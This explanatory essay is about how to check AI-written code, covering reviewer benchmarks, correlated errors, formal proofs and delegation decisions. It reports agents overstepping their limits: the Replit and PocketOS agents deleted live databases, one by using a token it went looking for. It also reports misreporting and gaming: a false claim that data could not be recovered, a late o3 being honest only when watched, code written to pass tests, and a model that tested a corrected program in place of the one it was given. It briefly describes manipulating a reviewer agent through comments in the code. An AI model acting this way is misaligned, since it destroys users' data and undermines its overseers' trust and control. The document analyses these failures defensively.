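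Teams can also repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it, especially when later work depends on the original. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that, in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. The researchers call this only suggestive, because they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files. They also warn that the share of reverts can look stable because the total number of changes is growing, and that their measures don't capture defects, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

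The study also left almost no time for faults missed by the most overloaded reviewers to surface, because output per developer reached double its old level only in April 2026, the last month of the data.

Tracing bugs back to their origin avoids some of these problems, because it counts repairs as well as reverts. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did this for merged pull requests and found that changes made with agents were not associated with a higher risk of defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found the opposite when they counted confirmed fixes within 30 days, so the question is still open. The tracing study identified bug fixes by words such as "crash" or "fix" in developers' descriptions of their changes. Like a count of reverts, it misses faults that nobody has found yet.

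## What AI reviewers and formal proofs can catch

At the software company that doubled its output, AI tools now review more pull requests than people do. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change, usually with access to the rest of the project, and comments on it as a colleague would. It reads far faster than an engineer and doesn't get tired.

### What AI reviewers find

In 2026, AI models found flaws in existing software faster than people could repair them. Most of that software had already passed review and testing, so these were escaped faults. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October,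 more than it had fixed in any earlier full year, and also credits language models, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Repairs are much slower than discovery. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Somebody has to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share holds, doubling the number of recorded flaws would also double the number exploited.

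These counts don't show how many flaws the models missed. To measure that, researchers need code with known faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) collects 174 pull requests from public Python projects, each of which introduced a defect that developers later found and fixed. When AI reviewers examined the original changes, the best two, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, caught about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1% of the defects. Because 78% of its comments were useful, a team that judged it only by the quality of its comments would have thought it was doing well.

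A catch rate of one third is close to the 30% median in the older survey of human reviews and inspections, but the faults were different, so the figures are only loosely comparable. The test may also have been too easy. Pereira and colleagues excluded defects that a model judged impossible to spot from the code, and took the rest from a benchmark that OpenAI retired in February 2026 because models had memorised some of its solutions. But they did not test the strongest models of late 2026. They advise teams to use AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide which changes to accept.

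Commercial tools do somewhat better when judged by developers' reactions. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) followed AI reviews of public pull requests and checked which comments developers acted on. CodeRabbit had the best coverage, flagging 49.9% of the problems developers went on to fix. Developers acted on 75.5% of Cubic's comments, the highest share of any tool. The coverage figure overstates how much the tool catches, because a problem that neither the tool nor the developer noticed isn't counted. In a separate set of 50 pull requests labelled by experts, six of the 136 known problems were missed by all 20 tools. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

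AI reviewers don't tire, but they may still read some code less carefully. The tools' combined score for coverage and reliability was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of up to 50 lines, mostly because they caught a smaller share of the problems. The agents in OverclaimBench also left files unread in long reviews. The AI review may be the last check a change gets, since more than half of the merged pull requests in CodeReviewBench showed no human activity after it.

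### Faults that both reviewers miss

A team can add a second AI reviewer, but how much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults escape both (0.2 × 0.2). If the misses tend to coincide, more escape. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models' shared errors, which simplifies when both have the same miss rate *m*:

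share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. With *m* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the share of faults that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the 0.04 expected if the misses were independent.

| Correlation of misses | Faults that escape both reviewers | Share of one reviewer's missed faults that the other catches |
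|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some faults are hard for both. The check in the earlier example misses 1% of common faults and 60% of a rare kind, so about 40 of 1,000 faults escape it when 50 are rare. If a second check has the same miss rates, and the two are independent within each kind of fault, about 18 faults escape both, almost all of them rare (50 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18). Full independence would imply fewer than two (4% of 4%). The correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.44. If training has pushed an agent's faults towards the rare kind, more of them will get past the first check, and the second will catch a smaller share of those.

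Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

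The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

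Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification. Agents from several companies wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line. Changing the programming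 language or the company did not prevent this mistake.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five AI-written programs on 224 programming problems. Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all five programs came from the same model.

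### Choosing a second reviewer

Models also share errors when they judge work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

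If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.39, then no number of judges is equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. Kohli did not test code review, but if the same correlation applied there, two reviewers that each catch a third of faults would together catch about 47%, compared with 56% if they were independent.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model in a group fails on the same task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that on 5.2% of the problems every model failed, about two and a half times the rate that their pairwise correlations implied. On 7.9% of Chen's programming tasks, every model tested failed. Voting cannot help in these cases, because no model gives a right answer.

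Using a reviewer model from a different company than the author model may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company more often gave the same wrong answer. But it also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

Gorbett and colleagues had models judge factual claims and read their verdicts from signals inside the models. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, it rose slightly. The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, the same cut in correlation reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Making the reviewers more accurate can help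 more than making them less alike. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each reviewer misses only 15% of faults, the share that both miss falls to 6.8%.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the same conclusion. In its experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A model then reviewed each solution and submitted a final version without running the code.

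| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions repaired | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's work a great deal, but the result was no better than Claude's own unreviewed solutions. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse by breaking 13 correct solutions. AI reviewers can be too critical as well as too lenient, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make them criticise correct code more often. A reviewer that only comments does less damage than one that rewrites the code, because somebody can still reject a bad suggestion.

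*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some evidence for using different models as reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the mixture. The results are tentative because Song worked alone and could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

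### Reviewers that believe the author

AI reviewers, like human ones, may read the author's account before they look at the code. Song describes an earlier pilot in which one agent did the work, a second verified it and a third directed them. When the later agents could see the earlier conclusions, they just confirmed them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a similar case from hardware design, where errors by one agent survived because the next agent accepted them. Greenblatt also found AI reviewers gullible. None of this measures how common the problem is, but a reviewer that accepts every claim in a work report will miss every false one, and adding more reviewers with the same habit doesn't help.

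Giving the reviewer evidence is safer than giving it conclusions. FaithDetector, for example, gave it the transcript along with the report. Starting a new session may do little by itself. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed its own work only slightly better in a new session than in the one where it had done the work, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A devious author could also manipulate the reviewing agent with text in the change itself, a risk *The End of Code Review* warns about. For instance, a code comment might claim that the security team has already approved the next function. The paper suggests requiring several different agents to agree before anyone accepts a change. That should stop some attacks, but it works less well when the agents share a weakness, as the paper acknowledges models from the same family may.

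### What a formal proof establishes

*The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that AI review needs a fixed standard to check against, so that one model's opinion isn't the only test of another's. The strictest form of this is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification.

The specification states in precise, formal language what the program must do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program does it. A checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are programs that check proofs and help a person or an AI model write them.

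Suppose that someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification: "For every input, each number in the output is no larger than the next." One program starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, placing each just before the first number that is larger. The proof needs two steps:

1. An empty list is in order, because it contains no pair of numbers that could be out of order.
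2. If a list is in order, it stays in order after an insertion, because every number before the new one is no larger and every number after it is larger.

The program starts with a sorted list and every insertion keeps it sorted, so the output is sorted however long the input is. This short argument covers every possible list, while a tester could try only some of them.

Here is another program that meets the same specification:

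```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

It throws away the input and returns an empty list, which is always in order. The proof is even shorter and the checker is right to accept it, because nobody specified that the program must keep the numbers. Repairing the specification takes more care than one might expect:

| What the specification requires, besides order | A program that meets it | Output for the list 3, 1, 3 |
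|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| The same number of items | Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| The same number of items, and the same set of different values | May repeat the wrong number | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value appears exactly as often as in the input | Has to sort the numbers | 1, 3, 3 |

Even the last version is incomplete for a list of customers sorted by surname, because it does not specify which of two Smiths comes first. The specification gap is the difference between what people write in a specification and what they want.

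The gap between what a proof covers and what the software must handle can have serious consequences. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post by someone who worked on Amazon's drone programme, describes collision-avoidance software that was formally verified, but only for ideal conditions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The post points out that nobody would need the software if everything flew that perfectly.

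### Why the author's honesty matters less

A valid proof holds no matter who wrote it. An author can influence a reviewer with tidy code or a confident explanation, but a proof checker tests only whether each step follows, without using the author's report on the work. It rejects an invalid proof whether the author is foolish or devious.

The payment routine that reports success after the bank declines a card cannot be proved to meet the specification "Report success only if the payment service has confirmed the payment." A proof would have to cover every path through the program, including the one on which the payment fails, and on that path the routine still reports success. This is true whether the author overlooked the problem or hid it, and even if every reviewer would have missed it.

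However, this protection covers only the properties in the specification. If one agent writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may succeed most easily by weakening the specification until almost any program meets it. Training that rewarded accepted proofs would reinforce this trick, just as training on weak tests reinforces writing special cases to pass them. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to write the specification, or at least read it closely. This is usually less work than reviewing the whole program, because a specification can leave out how the program works.

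### The checker, the compiler and the hardware

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. *Automation and Validation* argues that this is a minor worry, because experts have spent hundreds of working years on Rocq, and a wrong proof would get through only if its error happened to exploit an unknown bug. The post argues that you are far more likely to have proved the wrong thing.

That is persuasive for foolish errors, since a random mistake will rarely match a rare bug. It is less reassuring when training rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts, because the model may learn to exploit a bug in the checker. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, have closed more than 70 reports about ways to prove a false statement. One such way is enough to prove that a faulty program is correct, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

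Some proof assistants also let an author add assumptions, or mark a step as trusted so that the checker skips it. Honest experts may need these features, but a team that accepts proofs from an AI model should automatically search those proofs for them. Lean's documentation now describes a stricter way to check proofs from untrusted authors.

The compiler needs trust as well. It translates the source code that people read into the instructions that the computer runs, so a proof about the source code says nothing about what a bad compiler does to it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the trick in a lecture accepting the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize:

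1. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have spotted the change.
2. He added a second change, which took effect when the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. It inserted both changes into the new copy.
3. He compiled this version, installed it and deleted both changes from the source code. From then on, the installed compiler put them back every time somebody rebuilt it.

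The source code of the login program and the compiler now looked harmless. Even with a valid proof that the login program's source code accepted only the right password, the running program would still have let Thompson in. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In a Cambridge lecture, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) adapted this for AI, saying, "You can't trust code that no one totally created."

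Nobody can follow Thompson's rule literally, since it would mean building your own compiler and computer. But it suggests being most suspicious of changes to the compiler, the proof checker and the scripts that assemble the finished program, because an agent that can edit any of these could undermine every proof that depends on it. Verifying the compiler helps, but someone must still compile the checker that verifies it.

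Finally, a proof about a program normally assumes that the hardware works as designed. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same part of memory so rapidly that values stored nearby change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't protect against this.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal proofs were too slow and expensive for most software. *Automation and Validation* argues for having AI write them, because a system that is right 90% of the time is very valuable if you can identify the other 10%. A proof checker does this easily by rejecting failed proofs. AI models now write long machine-checked proofs, most visibly in mathematics, so writing the proof itself is becoming less of an obstacle.

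Some specialists in formal verification, including people building AI tools for it, object that formal methods are not "slopless". By slop they mean careless AI output that looks finished. A proof can be accidentally trivial, like the one for the sorting program that returned an empty list, or it can rest on a convenient assumption, such as that the program always finishes.

An AI model may also verify the wrong program. Most software is written in languages such as Python, so someone has to translate it into Lean before proving anything about it there. A model doing the translation may simplify the program and leave out the complicated part that contained the bug. Something similar happened when two of these specialists asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. The model corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported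 that it passed, which was no use to anyone running the original.

One partial remedy is to run the original and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results, but this has the same limits as other testing. Another is to write the program in Lean from the start, which avoids the translation, but few programmers know Lean.

A proof doesn't make careless work safe. Its main advantage is that it narrows what a reviewer has to check. Instead of looking for faults anywhere in the code, the reviewer can concentrate on whether the specification is right, what the proof assumes, and whether the verified program is the one that will run. These questions are hard, but they stay the same however much code the agent writes to meet the specification.

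Specifications are harder to write for software than for mathematics. Mathematicians usually agree on exactly what a famous conjecture says long before anyone proves it. A shop that wants a program to "handle refunds fairly" may not have decided what "fairly" means for a customer who paid half with a gift card, and a proof can't settle that question.

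## Deciding what to delegate in high-stakes settings

A proof can show that a program never deletes a customer's records, but it doesn't stop a coding agent with database access from deleting them itself. Agents have done this several times since 2025.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

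The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Lemkin could not roll it back. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, as Nolan reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). SaaStr calls the claim deceptive, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Unlike most false reports by agents, the claim made the damage look worse than it was, so it was probably a foolish error. It could still have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

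The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it. The app also used a single database for development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases, restricting the agent to the development one by default and making rollbacks easier. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. According to Replit's current documentation, the live database opens as read-only in the company's database tool. SaaStr welcomed the changes but wrote that they still didn't seem to enforce a code freeze.

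Backups are little use if the agent can delete them too. In April 2026, the car-rental software company PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When its credentials didn't work, the agent found another access token and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its recent backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the hosting company, Railway. Railway's system required no confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the data and issued tokens that worked in every environment.

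PocketOS had another backup, but it was three months old, so Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their later bookings from payment records and emails. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, but The Verge warns against relying on a chatbot's account of its own behaviour.

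The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident with Claude Code, which Nolan (2026) describes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. A set-up mistake on a new laptop made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev recover years of course data. Grigorev later wrote that letting the agent make and carry out the changes had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

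In all three cases, the agent could run a destructive command without anyone's approval. People with the same access make such mistakes too. Separate databases or a confirmation step would protect against mistakes by both agents and people.

### What Amazon disputes

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to Amazon's outages. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate" the system, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

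Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the event affected only a tool for viewing costs, in one of its 39 regions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, which the company called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

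Both accounts can be true, because Kiro could have made a bad choice that the engineer's permissions allowed it to carry out. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary tool could have done the same damage with those permissions. But an agent may use excess permissions that a person would have left alone, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for another token.

In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail site in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An outage on 2 March reportedly cost the company 120,000 orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). An internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).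 Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon also disputes reports of what it changed afterwards. It denies requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the press reports that described this rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Engineers working on the affected systems reportedly needed extra approvals and had to document their changes. That report is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rules applied to every change to a critical system, whether or not AI helped write it.

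In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI tools. Quinn also argues that one person acting on bad advice should not have been able to cause such a wide failure. Amazon partly concedes this, saying its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have".

It is hard to tell from such incidents how much AI has added to the total number of failures. Four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code, according to a survey reported by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *AI code causes real world production outages*. But most large organisations have had outages from human code too, so the figure can't show which is worse. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, warns against blaming every outage on a language model. In October 2025, a much larger AWS failure began when two automated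 processes interfered with each other and erased the network address of a major database service. The published cause did not involve AI-written code.

### How long a test would have to run

A cautious organisation might run an agent's code in a test environment until it seems safe. This works for modest standards of reliability but not for the strictest ones, where the necessary tests would take far too long.

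Suppose that a program fails at an average rate of *λ* times an hour, and that this rate stays constant. The probability that it runs for *N* hours without failing is e^(−*λN*). If it does run that long without failing, the 95% upper bound on *λ* is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λN*) = 0.05, so *λN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *λ* ≈ 3/*N*

| Testing without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
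|---|---|
| 1,000 hours (six weeks) | One failure in 333 hours |
| One year | One failure in about 2,900 hours (four months) |
| 1,000 copies for a year | One failure in about 2.9 million hours (333 years) |
| 342,000 copies for a year | One failure in a billion hours |

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their research on the subject began with requirements for some safety-critical systems, such as no more than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*N*, where *N* is the number of hours tested, so the test must run more than half as long again.

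Reliability is especially hard to show from operating hours when agents change the software often because, strictly speaking, every change creates a new program and restarts the count. If an agent updates a program every day and 1,000 copies are running, each version runs for at most 24,000 hours in total, which can rule out only failure rates above one in 8,000 hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Ricky Butler and George Finelli looked for ways around the problem and concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of life-critical software. Reliability growth models, which project future reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, still required too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program would help if they failed independently, but in an earlier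 paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that no experiment could justify that assumption at the low failure rates life-critical software requires. Knight and Leveson had already found versions failing together in software with much higher failure rates.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice. They found that this would support stronger claims, but not strong enough to solve the problem. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability we can claim for software with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

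Modest reliability claims can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. If an organization can tolerate one failed report a month, a few months of testing would give it most of the information it needs.

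### When use differs from testing

The 3/*N* bound also assumes that the program will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in testing. This assumption can fail for ordinary software, even when no AI is involved. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a fix that Microsoft made in July 2026 to the servers that handle traffic for its office software. The fix contained a bug that froze the servers under a certain type of load, and it was in use worldwide for more than three months before a major outage in November. If 1,000 servers had run for three months without trouble, the formula would have put the failure rate below one per 700,000 server-hours, but only for the types of load they had already handled.

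An agent can worsen the mismatch between tests and real use by writing code just to pass the tests. A program with a special case for each test input could pass those tests no matter how long they run, yet fail the first time a customer uses it. Testers can reduce this risk by using inputs the agent has never seen, preferably from records of real use.

The problem is harder when an agent keeps making decisions in live use. The late version of o3, for example, usually kept its promise only when it believed that a grader rewarded honesty. More testing under that belief would not show how it behaved without it. A partial remedy is to run the agent alongside the existing system on real inputs without letting its decisions take effect, but even this may be misleading if the agent can tell that its decisions don't count.

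### What safety standards ask for

Tests can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so safety standards also regulate how developers build and check the software. The main standards predate coding agents, and their requirements apply to code whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The aviation standard DO-178C, published in 2011, sorts software into five levels by the worst consequence of a failure. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives. They must trace the code to written requirements and use tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Someone other than the author must do some of the checks. A developer who prompts an agent and then approves its code would probably not count as independent.

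DO-178C also requires a tool to be qualified, or formally shown to be trustworthy for its job, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A company could therefore let an unqualified agent draft flight software and then put the draft through every normal check. But if the agent's own review replaced one of those checks, the company would have to qualify the agent. At the strictest level, qualification requires evidence about how the tool was developed comparable to the evidence for flight software itself. It is hard to see how anyone could supply this for a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of written requirements.

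Under the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail and assign it a safety class based on how badly the failure could hurt someone, after allowing for safeguards outside the software. The class determines how strictly they must control development. A drug pump with a mechanical limit on its dose could therefore fall into a lower class than one that relies on code alone. US rules also require manufacturers to validate software they use in their quality systems, which would presumably include an AI reviewer whose verdict counts as a check.

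The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires applicants to analyse whether one fault could disable several digital safety channels at once. If it could, they generally need a different way to perform the same function, or an analysis showing that the plant would stay safe without that function. Shared faults would be an obvious concern if the same AI model wrote the code for two channels, since even different models make some of the same mistakes.

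Critical infrastructure has no single rule of this kind. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety functions, sets its strictest level at fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for functions that run continuously. Showing this through operation alone would take some 34,000 years without a failure. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published advice on using AI in industrial control systems. The advice leaves people responsible for safety, but it is not legally binding, and it mainly covers AI that helps to run a plant rather than AI that writes the plant's software.

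### A rule for delegation

Most software is not subject to these standards, so its owners have to decide for themselves. A simple rule is to delegate a job if

saving > cost of checking + (chance of an escaped fault × damage it would do)

Suppose that an agent saves $2,000 on a job, that checking its work costs $500, and that the chance of an escaped fault is 0.2%. The remaining saving is $1,500, so delegation breaks even when the damage is

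$1,500 / 0.002 = $750,000

Delegation pays on average when an error would cost less than that figure. A broken layout on a small company's website would cost far less. Amazon's outage of 2 March would have cost more, since 120,000 lost orders come to $1.2 million even at an assumed profit of only $10 each.

The same rule can help decide how much checking to buy. If another $300 of checking would cut the chance of an escaped fault from 0.2% to 0.1%, it is worth buying whenever such a fault would cause more than $300,000 in damage ($300 / 0.001). With the extra checking, the break-even damage for the whole job rises to $1.2 million.

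Estimating the chance of an escaped fault is the hardest part. The 3/*N* formula works for jobs as well as hours, so a team needs about 1,500 jobs without an escaped fault before it can claim a rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. The team must also wait long enough for hidden faults to appear. If a fault could do $10 million of damage, the chance of one escaping would have to be below 0.015%, and showing that would take 20,000 jobs without an escaped fault.

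The damage from a fault is easier to control than the chance of one. The agent at PocketOS had a routine task in a staging environment, but its token could destroy the live database. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test also reached far beyond their task. An estimate of expected damage should therefore include the worst harm that the agent's access allows, even if the task is trivial. Cutting the chance of a fault from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the expected damage tenfold, but demonstrating the lower rate would take 15,000 jobs without a fault. Restricting the agent's access might achieve the same reduction, and an engineer can test the restriction in minutes by trying a forbidden command on a disposable copy.

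The damage must also include harm to other people. A manufacturer that saves $1,500 on a drug pump's software keeps the money, while the patients bear most of the risk. Pricing deaths in this way is controversial, and a company has no right to accept that risk for its patients just because the savings exceed the estimated harm.

### Damage that cannot be undone

Suppose that losing a database costs $20,000 if a backup works and $2 million if it doesn't. With a 0.2% chance of deletion, the expected loss is $40 with a perfect backup and $4,000 with none. If delegating the task saves about $1,500, it is worthwhile in the first case but not the second, and it breaks even if the backup has a 63% chance of working.

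But that figure assumes that the backup fails independently of the agent. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the data also deleted the recent backups. In the Replit case, the backup worked, but the agent had claimed that it wouldn't. A company should keep at least one copy that the agent can't reach, practise restoring it, and not rely on the agent's word about whether recovery is possible.

Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. If a company delegates 500 jobs a year, each with a 0.2% chance of an escaped fault, the chance of at least one such fault that year is about 63%. A large company can cover an occasional $750,000 loss with the savings from other jobs, but a small one might go bankrupt before it had saved that much. The small company would do better to limit its chance of ruin and not delegate jobs that would exceed that limit, even when delegating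 them would save money on average.

An agent can often do the reversible part of a job and leave the rest to a person. For example, it might write the command that removes old customer records and run it on a copy of the database. A person then compares the result with the original and runs the command on the live database. This takes some extra time, but the agent still does most of the work.

### Doubt about the author

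The 0.2% in the example might come from an agent that makes a fault in 20% of jobs and a check that misses 1% of them. If training has shaped the agent's faults to fit the check, the miss rate could be 60%, as it was for the rare kind of fault in the opening example. The chance of an escaped fault would then be 12% (0.20 × 0.60). Someone who is unsure which sort of agent they have should weight the two figures by how likely each seems. With a 5% chance of the worse sort, the result is

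0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 12% = 0.79%

| Chance that the faults are shaped to fit the check | Chance of an escaped fault | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | $750,000 |
| 1% | 0.32% | $472,000 |
| 5% | 0.79% | $190,000 |
| 20% | 2.56% | $59,000 |
| 100% | 12% | $12,500 |

A 5% doubt therefore cuts the acceptable damage by about three quarters. Money would be better spent on a different kind of check, or on limiting what the agent can damage, than on more of the same check. A separate backup works just as well after a devious error as after a foolish one.

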